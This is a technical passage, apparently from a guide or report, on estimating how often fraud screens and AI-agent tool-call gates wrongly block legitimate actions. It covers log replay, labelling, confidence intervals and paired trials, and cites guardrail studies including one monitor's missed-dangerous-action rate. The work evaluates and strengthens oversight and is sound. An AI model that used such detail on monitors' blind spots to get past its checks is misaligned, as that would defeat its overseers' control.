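Insurers have a related problem because they typically investigate only the claims with the highest predicted probability of fraud, as Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025) note in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*. In their simulations, estimates learned from claims selected this way could fail to approach the true values, however much data came in, while estimates from a partly random selection did approach them.

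### Estimating from similar payments

In *Virtual Control Group*, a study from Meta, Tocker (2022) says that product or regulatory constraints often rule out a pass-through sample in financial systems. Tocker instead tried to estimate how many blocked payments were fraudulent by using similar payments that were admitted. The study's "false positive rate" is the share of blocked payments that were legitimate, or one minus the block precision.

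He compared two ways of matching blocked payments with similar admitted ones. Propensity matching estimates how likely the system was to block each payment, then pairs each blocked payment with the admitted one whose likelihood is closest. Outcome matching fits a model to predict fraud using only admitted payments, then pairs each blocked payment with admitted ones that have a similar predicted risk and averages their actual outcomes. A simpler version skips the matching and averages the model's predictions for the blocked payments.

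Tocker tested these methods on simulated data, where the true answer was known. In one set of simulations, the fraud model had the correct mathematical form. In another, fraud depended partly on the square of one variable, which the model omitted. Each set had 1,000 rounds of 10,000 cases.

The real data came from a public set of 284,807 European card payments made over two days in 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. In each of 1,000 rounds, Tocker trained a mock blocking policy on four randomly chosen features and treated the 100 highest-scoring payments in the test half as blocked. The table gives the reported root-mean-square error, in percentage points, of the estimated share of fraud among blocked cases.

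| Method | Simulation, right form | Simulation, wrong form | Card data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome matching, 10 neighbors | 4.1 | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Outcome matching, 1 neighbor | 6.3 | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| Average predicted outcome | 3.0 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| Propensity matching, 1 neighbor | 48.3 | 49.0 | 8.0 |

Propensity matching failed completely in the simulations, probably because of the hard cut-off. Every blocked case was certain to be blocked, so its nearest admitted neighbors were the few cases just below the cut-off, and those few had to represent the whole blocked group. The method did much better on the card data, which surprised Tocker.

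The headline comparison on the card data, 3.8 for outcome matching against 8.0 for propensity matching, partly reflects that the first used ten neighbors and the second used one. With one neighbor each, the errors are 4.8 and 8.0. The reported numbers also contain a mistake. A root-mean-square error can't be smaller than the average absolute error, yet four of the six card-data values are, including the 8.0, for which the average absolute error is 9.8. The column may instead contain the standard deviation of the errors, which would fit all six rows. The root-mean-square errors would then be about 4.2 for outcome matching with ten neighbors and 11.9 for propensity matching, so outcome matching would still be more accurate.

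Outcome matching works only if a blocked payment is as likely to be fraudulent as an admitted payment with the same predicted risk. That condition fails if the blocking rule uses a signal that the fraud model lacks, or if a kind of fraud occurs only among blocked payments. Tocker advises including as many variables as possible and avoiding any that are often missing. The method also needs admitted payments that look about as risky as the blocked ones. His mock policy used only four features, so it probably let through many payments that looked risky on others. A better rule would let through fewer such payments, so the estimate would depend more on extrapolation.

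The intervals around these estimates depend on the same assumptions. In the simulation where the fraud model had the wrong form, Tocker's 95% intervals for outcome matching contained the true value only 76% of the time. An analyst working with real blocked payments would not notice this problem, because the true value is unknown.

### Back-tests, reviewers and customers

A back-test applies a proposed rule to past payments. When a merchant drafts a rule in Stripe's fraud product, Stripe searches the merchant's history for matching payments and sorts them by whether they led to a dispute or fraud warning, were refunded, were blocked or failed, or succeeded. This is good evidence about a new blocking rule because the payments it would newly stop all went through. Their outcomes are therefore known, except for recent payments that cardholders may still dispute.

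The same search is much less useful for a rule that would admit more payments. Stripe acknowledges in its documentation that a merchant cannot know which of the blocked charges would have been fraudulent, and recommends reading through the list of matches. A back-test can therefore estimate how many false declines a stricter rule would add, but not how many an existing rule already causes.

Human reviewers can estimate how many declines were wrong by judging a random sample of blocked payments, which lets no fraud through. A reviewer may recognize a regular customer or an address that fits earlier orders. But a blocked payment has no outcome to check the verdict against, and Tocker calls such labels extremely noisy. A payment company can test the same reviewers by having them judge admitted payments without seeing the outcomes, then comparing their verdicts with later chargebacks. However,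 admitted payments may be easier to judge than blocked ones.

A complaint can prove that a rule is faulty, as in Manapat's example of a merchant who calls Stripe because customers it knows to be good can't pay. But the number of complaints is at best a rough minimum for the number of false declines, because many customers leave without complaining. A study of 20 million US debit cardholders, reported in ABA Banking Journal (2020) in an article from the payment processor Fiserv, suggests that 20% stop using a card after declines. Fraudsters can complain too, so an unverified complaint is weak evidence of a false decline.

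Customers who come back provide stronger evidence. If someone whose payment failed proves their identity, pays successfully and never disputes the charge, the decline was probably wrong. A second attempt alone doesn't show this, since fraudsters also retry. Passing an extra check isn't conclusive either. Stripe warns that a fraudster can sometimes get through 3D Secure, a check by the cardholder's bank, without facing a challenge. Returning customers also aren't a random sample of everyone who was declined. Someone who needs a plane ticket today will try harder than someone buying a T-shirt, so the share of returning customers who turn out to be legitimate can't be applied to the rest.

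### What the published figures count

Published rates of false declines range from 0.1% to 15%, mainly because they use different denominators. Stripe's figure is for its own fraud system. Finextra's *Are false declines costing you more than actual fraud?* repeats a figure from the payment company Worldpay. The analyst firm Javelin Strategy & Research published two more, one in *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* and the other in an earlier report covered by Digital Transactions.

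| Figure | Divided by | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | legitimate payments on Stripe | Stripe, about its own product |
| 11% | US online transactions | Worldpay, repeated by Finextra |
| 6.7% in 2017 | US consumers | Javelin Strategy & Research |
| 15% in one year | US cardholders | Javelin, reported by Digital Transactions |

Only Stripe's number is a false-positive rate in the sense used here, and Stripe doesn't explain how it calculated the number. The rate also covers only payments that Stripe's own system blocks. Banks decline payments too, and customers may not know which company refused theirs. Worldpay's figure may include bank refusals, which could explain part of the gap between 0.1% and 11%.

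Javelin counts people who had at least one false decline. Surveys have an advantage because honest cardholders know they made the purchase themselves, which the payment firm can't see. But they may not know why the payment failed, and a share of people is not a rate per payment. If a system wrongly declines 0.1% of legitimate payments at random, someone who makes 200 payments a year has an 18% chance of at least one false decline. Stripe's 0.1% and Javelin's 15% could therefore both be true. Worldpay's 11% is harder to reconcile with them. If it applied evenly to everyone, 69% of people would have a false decline within ten online purchases.

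Dollar amounts are even harder to interpret. The Javelin report with the 15% figure estimated that false declines caused $118 billion in lost sales, compared with $9 billion in actual card fraud. That is nearly $3,600 in a single year for each of the 33 million people affected. If some of them then paid with another card, the merchants did not lose those sales. The article in ABA Banking Journal cites another analyst firm, Aite Group, which projected losses of $443 billion by 2021.

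All of these false-decline figures come from analyst firms or from payment companies, many of which sell fraud screening. France's official figure measures successful fraud, which corresponds to a gate's false allows. The country's payment-security observatory, OSMP (2026), whose report the Banque de France publishes, puts card fraud at 47 euros for every 100,000 euros paid (0.047% by value). A country could lower this figure by declining more legitimate payments.

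Stripe advises merchants comparing fraud systems to ask about accuracy on their own mix of transactions and the false-positive rate at their target fraud level. The vendor should also say whether that rate comes from a pass-through sample, from reviewers or from a model's estimate, and how long it waited for chargebacks.

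## Replaying recorded tool calls through the rules

An operator can back-test a gate, much as merchants back-test payment rules, by running its rules over tool calls that an agent made without the gate and counting how many it would have blocked. This method suits a deterministic gate, which gives the same result offline as live if the replay supplies the same input. Replay is also fast. The gate that Yu and colleagues compiled took an average of 3 microseconds per call over 1,801 replayed calls.

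### Faults visible in the rules themselves

Some rules can't work on any traffic, and an engineer can find them before opening a log. In the NOMOS compiler, a language model turns each policy sentence into candidate rules, and ordinary code then checks every candidate against the list of tools. The code needs the tools' parameters, a table of the tools that can satisfy each condition, and a table of the arguments each condition reads.

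The retail policy, for instance, requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool until authentication succeeds, including the two lookup tools that perform it. An agent under this rule could never call any tool. The compiler exempted the two lookup tools and kept the rest of the rule.

The checks repaired or rejected 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones:

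| Defect | Airline (79 candidates) | Retail (53 candidates) |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | 0 | 4 |
| A confirmation rule covers tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| The rule reads an argument that the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool can satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers "all tools" and the compiler can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |
| Total | 29 | 7 |

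These are shares of raw candidates. The model processed each policy five times, so most rules turned up more than once, and the compiler ended up with only 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. Yu and colleagues got a better measure of the danger by drawing a fresh pool of candidates and switching off all the checks. Without the checks, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function. With the checks on, the same pool produced 8 airline rules and 4 retail rules, all of which could function.

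A stronger model made some of the same mistakes. Six of its 91 candidate rules for the airline read an argument that the tool lacks. It also wrote a rule that required authentication for all 14 airline tools. The airline has no tool for authentication, so the rule would have refused every call.

Most of these checks work equally well on handwritten rules, but they examine one rule at a time, so two rules can pass even if each blocks the tool that would satisfy the other. Yu and colleagues built such a pair, and it loaded without an error. The checks also can't verify that a rule matches the meaning of its policy sentence, so the basic-economy rule that wrongly stops cabin upgrades passed all of them.

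### Recording what each call saw

To replay a call, an engineer needs the tool's name, the arguments and everything else the rules read. In *Guardrails as Infrastructure*, Sigdel and Baral (2026) propose a log with one line per call. Each line holds the tool, its arguments, the run and step, and context such as the working folder and code version. Verdicts go into a separate file, labeled with the same run and step, so an engineer can run new rules over old calls and compare the results line by line.

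The replay has to use the state at the time the agent made the call. The τ²-bench airline lets customers cancel within 24 hours of booking. If an engineer replays a week-old log against today's clock, the gate will refuse every cancellation that relied on this window. Rules that count calls, such as a limit of ten a minute, need the complete sequence in order, so the engineer shouldn't remove calls from the log before the replay.

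Saved logs can omit calls that the model sent. *Hearsay* (2026) compared the calls a model sent with those saved by SWE-agent, a coding agent, and found that 37 of 412 (9%) were missing. SWE-agent had discarded 21 because the model sent several calls at once, and 14 because they included an argument it doesn't accept. The other two were unexplained. Discarded calls belong in a replay only if the gate will sit before SWE-agent's own checks, because a gate after those checks would never receive them. It is therefore safest to record calls at the point where the gate will go.

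A log from an agent that already had a gate is harder to use, because the refused calls have no results and the agent chose its later calls in response to the refusals. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) gives a similar warning about replaying work queues, whose records omit any work the old policy rejected. An operator who wants a log unaffected by refusals usually has to collect it in a test environment or before the first gate goes live.

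### Running every rule and labelling the results

Reddy and colleagues stop at the first rejection, which is sensible in live use but hides what the later gates would have done. A replay should run every rule on every call and record each refusal separately. An engineer can then see whether removing a faulty rule would let any blocked calls through, or whether another rule would still block them.

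People then label the refusals using a standard they set in advance. Without labels, the counts show only where a gate refuses calls. *POLAR* (2026) sorts 1,745 refusals by reason and by domain and finds, for example, that retail had the most. However, it acknowledges that nobody independently labelled the refusals as harmful or benign.

Reviewers should also note why each false block happened, because the cause usually suggests a fix. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) does this for 22 runs with false alarms. In 15 of them, the user had authorized the recipient only in free text, which the allowlist doesn't use. Another rule, meant to catch agents stuck in a loop, fired after more than three identical calls, so it also flagged an agent that reread a list of email labels while creating new ones.

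Finally, reviewers label a random sample of the admitted calls. Yu and colleagues' hand-written rules missed three retail violations, which the audit found only because it included calls that those rules had passed. Reviewers also need this sample to get from block precision to the other two error rates. Suppose a log holds 10,000 refund calls and the gate would refuse 300 of them. Reviewers label all 300 and find 240 correct refusals and 60 false blocks. They also label 200 of the 9,700 admitted calls and find two that the gate should have stopped, or an estimated 97 among all 9,700.

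- Block precision = 240 ÷ 300 = 80%.
- False-positive rate = 60 ÷ (60 + 9,603) = 0.6%.
- False-negative rate = 97 ÷ (97 + 240) = 29%.

If the reviewers had found one bad call in the sample instead of two, the false-negative rate would be 17%. With three, it would be 38%. The false-positive rate would stay at 0.6% either way, so a modest sample is enough to estimate the false-positive rate but not the false-negative rate.

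Evaluators should break down the results by rule and by tool, and state whether each rate is per call or per run. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites monitors that fired on 29.3% of benign runs when applied to recorded traces. A run contains many calls, so the rate per call could be far lower.

### One condition on two tools

Yu and colleagues replayed their rules over the runs of an agent without a gate. They looked only at runs in which the agent had passed its task, instead of labelling calls by hand. For each pairing of a rule with a tool, they computed the share of calls in those runs that the gate would have refused. A good rule should rarely refuse calls in successful runs, so they flagged any pairing whose share reached 90%.

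The replay exposed a serious fault during development, on the telecom tasks of τ²-bench. Under the policy, the agent must check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler instead produced a rule that forbids payment requests while a bill is overdue, the only time they are appropriate. The rule passed every structural check, but in the replay it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs (96%). Those requests occurred in about half of the 96 successful runs.

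The same condition also guarded the tool that resumes a customer's phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. Yu and colleagues considered this use correct and kept it, so deleting the whole rule would have removed a sound safeguard. A single refusal rate across both tools would have hidden the problem, since 47 refusals in 93 calls is 51%, well below the threshold for a flag.

On the airline and retail tasks, no pairing reached a 90% refusal rate. The highest rate was for flight bookings, where the gate refused 5 of 6 calls. It also refused 31 of 43 flight changes and, in retail, 12 of 38 order cancellations. Most of the refusals in the two domains were for a second change made after a single "yes", which a live agent could have resolved by asking again.

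A threshold of 90% catches only rules that are wrong nearly all the time. The basic-economy rule blocked 35% of all calls to the flight-change tool, accounting for 15 of its 31 refusals. At least four of those 15 blocks were false, but the rule was far below the threshold for a flag. Fourteen of the 15 also came from one task, so a slightly different set of tasks might not have exposed the fault.

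Task success is a rough substitute for labels. If every change needs its own confirmation, 17 of the 98 successful airline runs and 52 of the 239 successful retail runs contained a violation, so a gate would have been right to refuse some calls in those runs. One airline pairing, which requires confirmation before the agent sends a compensation certificate, had no calls in successful runs. Yu and colleagues rightly report it as unobserved rather than as a pass.

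### Five gates and one average

Averaging the results for the five gates that Reddy and colleagues audited hides how much the gates differ. Their rejections came from live runs with the gates switched on, not from a replay, but an engineer would break down replay results by gate in the same way.

| Gate | Rejections | Correct | False | Block precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | 0 | 100% |
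| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 3 | 83% |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 20 | 78% |
| Baggage charges | 42 | 2 | 40 | 5% |
| All five, added together | 320 | 257 | 63 | 80% |

The baggage gate is wrong almost every time it fires and causes 40 of the 63 false blocks, so the overall precision of 80% does not mean that all the rules are a little too strict. The other four gates together have a precision of 92%. The average also depends on how often each gate fires. The cancellation gate produced half of all the rejections, and if it had fired half as often, the same five gates would have averaged about 74%.

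None of these figures is a false-positive rate, because the audit doesn't count the legitimate calls that each gate admitted. The baggage gate's 40 false blocks would mean a false-positive rate of 80% if it also admitted 10 legitimate baggage updates, but only 10% if it admitted 360. The read-before-write gate applies to every kind of write, so its 20 false blocks could be a small share of the legitimate calls it checked.

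A count of live rejections can also include the same mistake several times. On one task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted plan in any of its five trials. Reddy and colleagues also tested the gates on the full set of tasks, with none held out, and they acknowledge that testing frozen gates on new tasks would be cleaner.

### Testing with calls chosen as harmless

A tester can also give the gate only calls known to be legitimate, instead of replaying the log. Every refusal is then a false block, so the share of calls refused is the false-positive rate for those calls.

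*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes an agent firewall that scans the arguments of each call for 22 suspicious patterns. The firewall produced six false positives (1.2%) on 500 benign calls "sampled from production-like workflows", which included database queries, file reads, API requests and text processing. All six were legitimate database queries with an OR in the filter, as in a search for orders that are late or damaged. The firewall checks for this pattern because attackers often add an OR condition to make a query return every record.

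The 1.2% false-positive rate depends on how many of the 500 calls were database queries, and Yuan and colleagues give no breakdown by tool. If 100 calls were database queries, the rate was 6% for those and zero for everything else. If 50 were, it was 12% for those. An agent that mostly queries databases could therefore have a false-positive rate several times the published one.

They also don't describe the workflows or how they drew the sample. Most of the calls they mention read data, so we can infer little from the result about refunds or deletions, which an operator is more likely to want to gate. The firewall also holds high-risk calls for human review and limits each agent to 100 requests a minute. The results don't include a separate count of benign calls that either mechanism delayed or stopped.

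*Parallax* (2026) reports a similar test with 50 actions typical of software development. Its default settings blocked none of them, while its maximum-security settings blocked 18 (36%). Its fixed rules caused no false blocks under either setting. The default settings skip a trained classifier for the types of action that tend to trigger its false alarms. If the designers used these 50 actions to choose those types, the 0% is weak evidence of how often the default settings would block new legitimate actions. *Parallax* also claims a rate of 0% for turns in which the agent has no tools loaded, but that rate is undefined because those turns contain no legitimate calls.

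Sigdel and Baral constructed whole sequences of calls and altered 20% of the eligible ones to make them harmful. Their two strictest sets of rules stopped 60% and 68% of the unsafe actions, and both had a false block rate of 6.7%, averaged over five groups of tasks. That average would be the same if the rules blocked a third of the benign calls in one group and none in the other four, which is another reason to report results by tool.

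### When a gate judges the tool's code

Gates that decide by analyzing a tool's code tend to refuse too many calls. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using the example of a tool that writes a file to whatever path the agent supplies. Suppose the policy allows writing only inside the project folder. The analysis runs before any call, so it has to consider every path the agent might supply, including paths outside the folder. A gate that relies on this analysis alone has to refuse every call to the tool, even those that would have stayed inside the folder, so its false-positive rate for that tool is 100%.

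Adam and colleagues recorded sessions between a user, a Claude model and a tool server, then replayed the same messages under different protections. They used three scenarios, each with a legitimate and a harmful version. Code analysis alone blocked all three harmful versions, but it also blocked one legitimate session, in which the user wanted to save a key in the project folder and edit a start-up file. A fixed sandbox around the whole server blocked the same legitimate session, because it forbids edits to start-up files, and it let two harmful versions through. When they combined the analysis with a check on the actual path at run time, all six outcomes were correct.

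Six sessions are enough to demonstrate the problem but too few to measure how common it is. The prototype analyzes tools written in Rust, whose strict rules make code easier to analyze. Adam and colleagues expect more false refusals for tools in Python and JavaScript. The analysis also relies on worst-case assumptions about shell commands, databases and web services, because their internals can't be analyzed.

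### What the log leaves out

After a refusal, a replay continues with whatever the agent did when no gate was present. A live agent would have received the reason for the refusal and might have acted differently. In one airline run with the gate on, a customer confirmed a booking, but the first attempt failed because of a formatting error. The agent retried without asking again, and the gate blocked the retry because the customer's confirmation counted only for the first attempt. Asking the customer to confirm again would have solved this, but the agent apologized and transferred the customer to a person.

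A replay can't show whether a blocked call would have briefly delayed the agent or caused the task to fail. Hashemi Rad and colleagues could tell the two apart in TACT-Bench only because they ran the agent live.

The log also contains the effects of calls that the gate would have stopped. If the gate refuses a $750 refund in a replay, the records still show the refund as paid, and later verdicts may depend on those records. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) avoids this by ending each replayed episode just before the first blocked call. This gives a per-episode block rate that those effects don't distort, but no verdicts on later calls. It also saved its guard's graded responses, so it could test a stricter blocking rule without running the model again. For one version of the guard, the stricter rule raised the share of benign episodes blocked from 3.6% to 14.6%.

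Replay and live gating may still give similar overall deny rates. Yu and colleagues' rules refused 228 of 353 proposed changes (65%) in the log of the ungated airline agent, and 226 of 342 (66%) when the same model ran with the gate on. This is only one comparison, and similar totals don't mean the rules refused the same calls.

The same rules can block a very different share of calls when the agent runs on a different model. When Yu and colleagues switched the airline agent from Gemma to Llama and kept the same ten rules, the live gate blocked 250 changes and allowed 28, a deny rate of 90%. Reddy and colleagues' four main gates rejected at least one call in 83 of 250 runs with gpt-4o-mini, but in 43 of 250 with the more capable gpt-5.2. A new model may also find legitimate ways to do a task that the old one never tried, and the old log can't show whether the gate would block them. An operator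 who changes the agent's model therefore needs a new log.

*StateGuard* (2026) produces training data by replaying a recorded run up to a chosen step, substituting a different action and letting the agents continue live. The same procedure could help with the fixed continuation of a recorded run. An engineer could replay the run up to the gate's refusal, return the refusal to the agent and see whether it recovers. This requires a test environment that can restore the state at that step. The agent may also respond differently each time, so each refusal would need several live continuations.

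## How many calls a test needs, and what a per-call rate means for a whole task

A test on a different sample of calls would give a somewhat different rate, and a confidence interval shows how different it could plausibly be. If a tester repeated the test many times, about 95% of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true rate. For rare events such as false blocks, the Wilson interval is a good choice. With k false blocks in n legitimate calls, p = k ÷ n and z = 1.96, it extends by the half-width on each side of the center:

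center = (p + z² ÷ 2n) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

half-width = z ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n) × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)

The textbook interval, p ± z√(p(1 − p) ÷ n), is simpler but unreliable near zero. If a test finds no false blocks, the interval has zero width, as if the test had proved that the gate never blocks a legitimate action. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) compared the textbook and Wilson intervals in simulations based on agents that operate mobile apps, whose success rates were mostly close to 0% or 100%. With three attempts per task set-up, the textbook interval contained the true rate 25% of the time, and the Wilson interval about 95%.

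### Three published results

The table gives Wilson intervals for the firewall test by Yuan and colleagues and for two results from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a language model approves or blocks the agent's actions, so it isn't a deterministic gate, but the intervals are calculated the same way.

| Result | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall, false blocks | 6 of 500 | 1.2% | 0.55% to 2.6% |
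| Auto mode, false blocks | 40 of 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.29% to 0.54% |
| Auto mode, missed dangerous actions | 9 of 52 | 17% | 9% to 30% |

Yuan and colleagues publish their count of six. Anthropic gives only percentages and sample sizes, so the counts of 40 and 9 are inferred. Any count from 35 to 44 would round to 0.4%. The 9 is less certain, because Anthropic also reports that the classifier's first stage missed 6.6% of the same 52 actions, which is 3.4 actions. Since that isn't a whole number, the published rates may be averages over several runs.

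The firewall's true rate could be as low as one false block in 180 calls or as high as one in 39. The margin of error as a share of the rate depends almost entirely on the number of false blocks, k, and is roughly 1.96 ÷ √k. It is about ±31% with 40 false blocks and ±80% with six. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) argues for setting the margin relative to the rate for this reason. Around a rate of 0.4%, a margin of one percentage point would include everything from zero to 1.4%.

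These intervals cover only the luck of the draw. They don't allow for wrong labels, or for test calls that differ from live traffic.

### When a test finds no false blocks

If a gate's true false-positive rate is p, the chance that it blocks none of n independent legitimate calls is (1 − p)^n. When a test produces no false blocks, the 95% upper confidence limit on p is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.0. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that a trial did not observe. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

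*Parallax* reports a false-block rate of 0% from 50 legitimate actions, but by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 6%. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 legitimate calls with no false blocks.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm in a trial before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. For a gate, the equivalent question is whether anyone labelled the refusals.

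A good gate can also easily fail a test of 3,000 calls. If its true false-block rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of finishing the test without a false block. To give such a gate an 80% chance of passing, a tester needs about 19,400 calls and can then accept up to 12 false blocks. The tester has to set both numbers before the test, because adding calls after a failure until the result looks acceptable makes the bound too low.

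### Calls from one session resemble each other

All these formulas assume that calls are independent, but calls from one session share a user, a task and a set of records, so a rule that misjudges one call is likely to misjudge several. In one harmless TACT-Bench task, the back office had already approved a customer's refund. Policy-Guard, the defense that uses a model, blocked the refund call three times for the same mistaken reason, and the agent transferred the customer to a person. A per-call count records three false blocks, although they all came from one fault.

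The intraclass correlation r measures this resemblance. It is the share of the total variation that lies between sessions, so it is 0 if calls within a session are no more alike than calls from different sessions, and 1 if they all have the same result. With m calls in each session, the variance of the measured rate grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

With 100 calls a session and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so a log of 10,000 calls carries about as much information as 1,700 independent calls (10,000 ÷ 5.95). If Anthropic's 10,000 calls had this structure, the interval around 0.4% would widen from 0.29%–0.54% to about 0.19%–0.84%.

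The 0.05 is an illustration, since the correlation for a gate depends on its rules and its traffic. In education research, where students are grouped in classes, *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations between 0 and 0.20. Asking a model judge about the same refusal ten times adds little information, because its repeated verdicts are far more correlated than that. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times and found that, on one benchmark, the ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

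Longer sessions don't help much. However many calls a session contains, it gives no more information than 1 ÷ r independent calls, where r is the correlation between calls in the same session. At a correlation of 0.05, that limit is 20 calls. A tester who can label only a fixed number of calls therefore learns more by labelling a few from each of many sessions than by labelling every call in a few sessions.

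Sessions of unequal length increase the design effect further. *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, the plan for a stroke study, uses a version of the formula that replaces m with m × (1 + cv²), where cv is the standard deviation of the cluster sizes divided by their mean. If session lengths have a mean and standard deviation of 100 calls, the design effect rises to 10.95, and the 10,000 calls provide about as much information as 900 independent calls.

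Copies of a task can inflate a sample in the same way. Hashemi Rad and colleagues found no false blocks by Tool-Guard, their deterministic gate, in 1,242 harmless episodes. If the episodes were independent, the rule of three would put the share with a false block below 0.24%. But they come from only 23 hand-written tasks, each in nine copies with different names and other details, run with six models. A fixed rule will usually treat a refund for Elena the same as a refund for Maria. If only the 23 tasks count as independent, the upper limit rises to 12%. The appropriate limit is somewhere between the two, because different models take different routes through the same task.

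### Resampling whole sessions

A tester can get a sound interval without knowing the correlation by applying the bootstrap, which Stripe uses on single payments, to whole sessions. The tester repeatedly draws a sample of sessions with replacement, keeps every call in each session drawn, and calculates the rate for each sample. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of those rates.

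If the log contains several runs of the same task, the tester should draw whole tasks, each with all its runs. In simulations by D'Oro and colleagues, 95% intervals contained the true score 17% of the time when they resampled only the repeated runs. This rose to 56% when they also resampled the app's data and appearance, and reached 95% only when they resampled the tasks as well.

A formula can do the same job. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a clustered standard error, which adds to the usual variance a term for every pair of results from the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34, so the test was about as precise as one with a tenth as many independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%. Miller recommends reporting the number of groups along with the number of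 questions, and people evaluating a gate could likewise report the number of sessions.

Both methods need a reasonable number of sessions, and both fail if there are no false blocks, because every resample then gives a rate of zero. In that case, the tester can apply the rule of three to sessions. If 300 independent sessions contain no false block, at most about 1% of sessions have one, even if the calls within a session are strongly correlated.

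Neither method creates variety that the log lacks. For example, the firewall's six false blocks all came from one pattern, and resampling can't show how its other patterns would err. Rerunning an identical call through a deterministic gate with the same records adds no information.

### From calls to tasks

An agent's user notices whether a task gets done, and a task may need many calls. If each of n legitimate calls has an independent chance p of a false block, the share of tasks with at least one is:

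1 − (1 − p)^n

At a false-block rate of 0.4% per call, 33% of tasks with 100 calls have at least one false block, and at 1.2%, 45% of tasks with 50 calls do. Given the intervals in the first table, the 33% could be anywhere from 26% to 42%, and the 45% anywhere from 24% to 73%.

Here n is the number of legitimate calls that the gate checks, which may be much smaller than the total number of calls in the task. In TACT-Bench, the two defenses check only calls that change something, and a harmless episode has about one such call. Policy-Guard blocked 28% of these calls, rightly or wrongly, and intervened in 25% of the episodes. The share of episodes is lower because some episodes had no such calls and others had several blocked.

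Some evaluations publish only the rate per task. *DreamGuard* (2026), which describes a model-based guardrail, defines its false-positive rate as the share of safe runs with any intervention. The monitors that *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* cites fired on 29.3% of benign runs. If they fired independently on each call, a per-call rate of 0.7% would produce that figure in runs of 50 calls, and a rate of 3.4% would produce it in runs of ten.

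The formula also overstates the share of affected tasks when task lengths vary. If half of an agent's tasks have 10 calls and half have 190, the average is still 100, but a per-call rate of 0.4% affects 29% of tasks instead of the 33% the formula gives.

Clustering has a larger effect. At 0.4% per call, 100 tasks of 100 calls contain 40 false blocks on average. If no task has more than one, 40% of tasks are affected. If they come in groups of four, 10% are. If calls in the same task have a correlation of 0.05 and per-task rates follow a beta distribution (a common model), about 13% of tasks are affected, with about three false blocks each on average. Clustering therefore leaves more tasks unaffected, though it also makes the measured rate less certain.

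A false block does not always end a task, because the agent may retry, ask for confirmation or find another route. If each false block has a chance q of ending the task, p × q replaces p in the formula. With p = 0.4% and q = 25%, a false block would end 9.5% of 100-call tasks, compared with the 33% that have at least one. Repeated blocks are a greater risk than this suggests, because Anthropic stops a session after three denials in a row. Three independent false blocks in a row would be extremely rare at 0.4%, so in nearly all sessions stopped by false blocks alone, the classifier would have repeated the same mistake.

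### Sample sizes for common targets

An operator can derive the per-call limit from a target for whole tasks. If at most 5% of 100-call tasks may contain a false block, the per-call rate can be at most about 0.05%, assuming false blocks are independent across calls. Showing that takes about 5,800 legitimate calls without a false block. Running 59 complete tasks without a false block supports the same 5% limit directly. This requires no assumption about the calls within each task, but the tasks must be independent and typical of live use.

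The table gives the approximate number of legitimate calls a test needs at four per-call rates. The "80% chance" column assumes that the gate's true rate is half the limit. The last two columns give the number needed to estimate the rate to within a quarter of its value, for example 0.1% plus or minus 0.025 percentage points.

| Per-call rate | Show it is lower, with no false block | Show it is lower, with an 80% chance of passing | Estimate it within a quarter, independent calls | Same estimate, sessions of 100 calls, r = 0.05 |
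|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1,900 | 6,100 | 36,000 |
| 0.5% | 600 | 3,900 | 12,200 | 73,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 19,400 | 61,400 | 365,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 194,000 | 615,000 | 3.7 million |

The same numbers apply to the false-negative rate, but the test calls must be harmful. To show that a gate misses fewer than 1% of harmful calls, a test needs about 300 of them, and the gate must stop every one. If 0.1% of calls are harmful, a log would need about 300,000 calls to contain that many.

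## Running the same tasks with and without the gate

A tester has to run an agent live to see how it responds to a refusal. In a paired trial, the agent attempts the same tasks with the gate on and off, and the same scorer grades both sets of runs. The model, instructions, tools and starting records also stay the same. The final score reflects whether the agent retries a refused call, asks the customer to confirm or gives up.

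Pairing cancels out differences in difficulty between tasks:

effect of the gate = average over tasks of (success rate with the gate − success rate without it)

Agents behave differently from run to run, even at settings meant to remove randomness, so each task needs several runs in each condition. To get a confidence interval, the tester resamples whole tasks, keeping each task's runs from both conditions together.

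Some noise still remains. Reddy and colleagues ran a gate on BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, and it never fired in 200 entries. The gate can't have affected the results, yet the success rate was 52.5% without it and 51.0% with it.

### τ²-bench and AgentDojo

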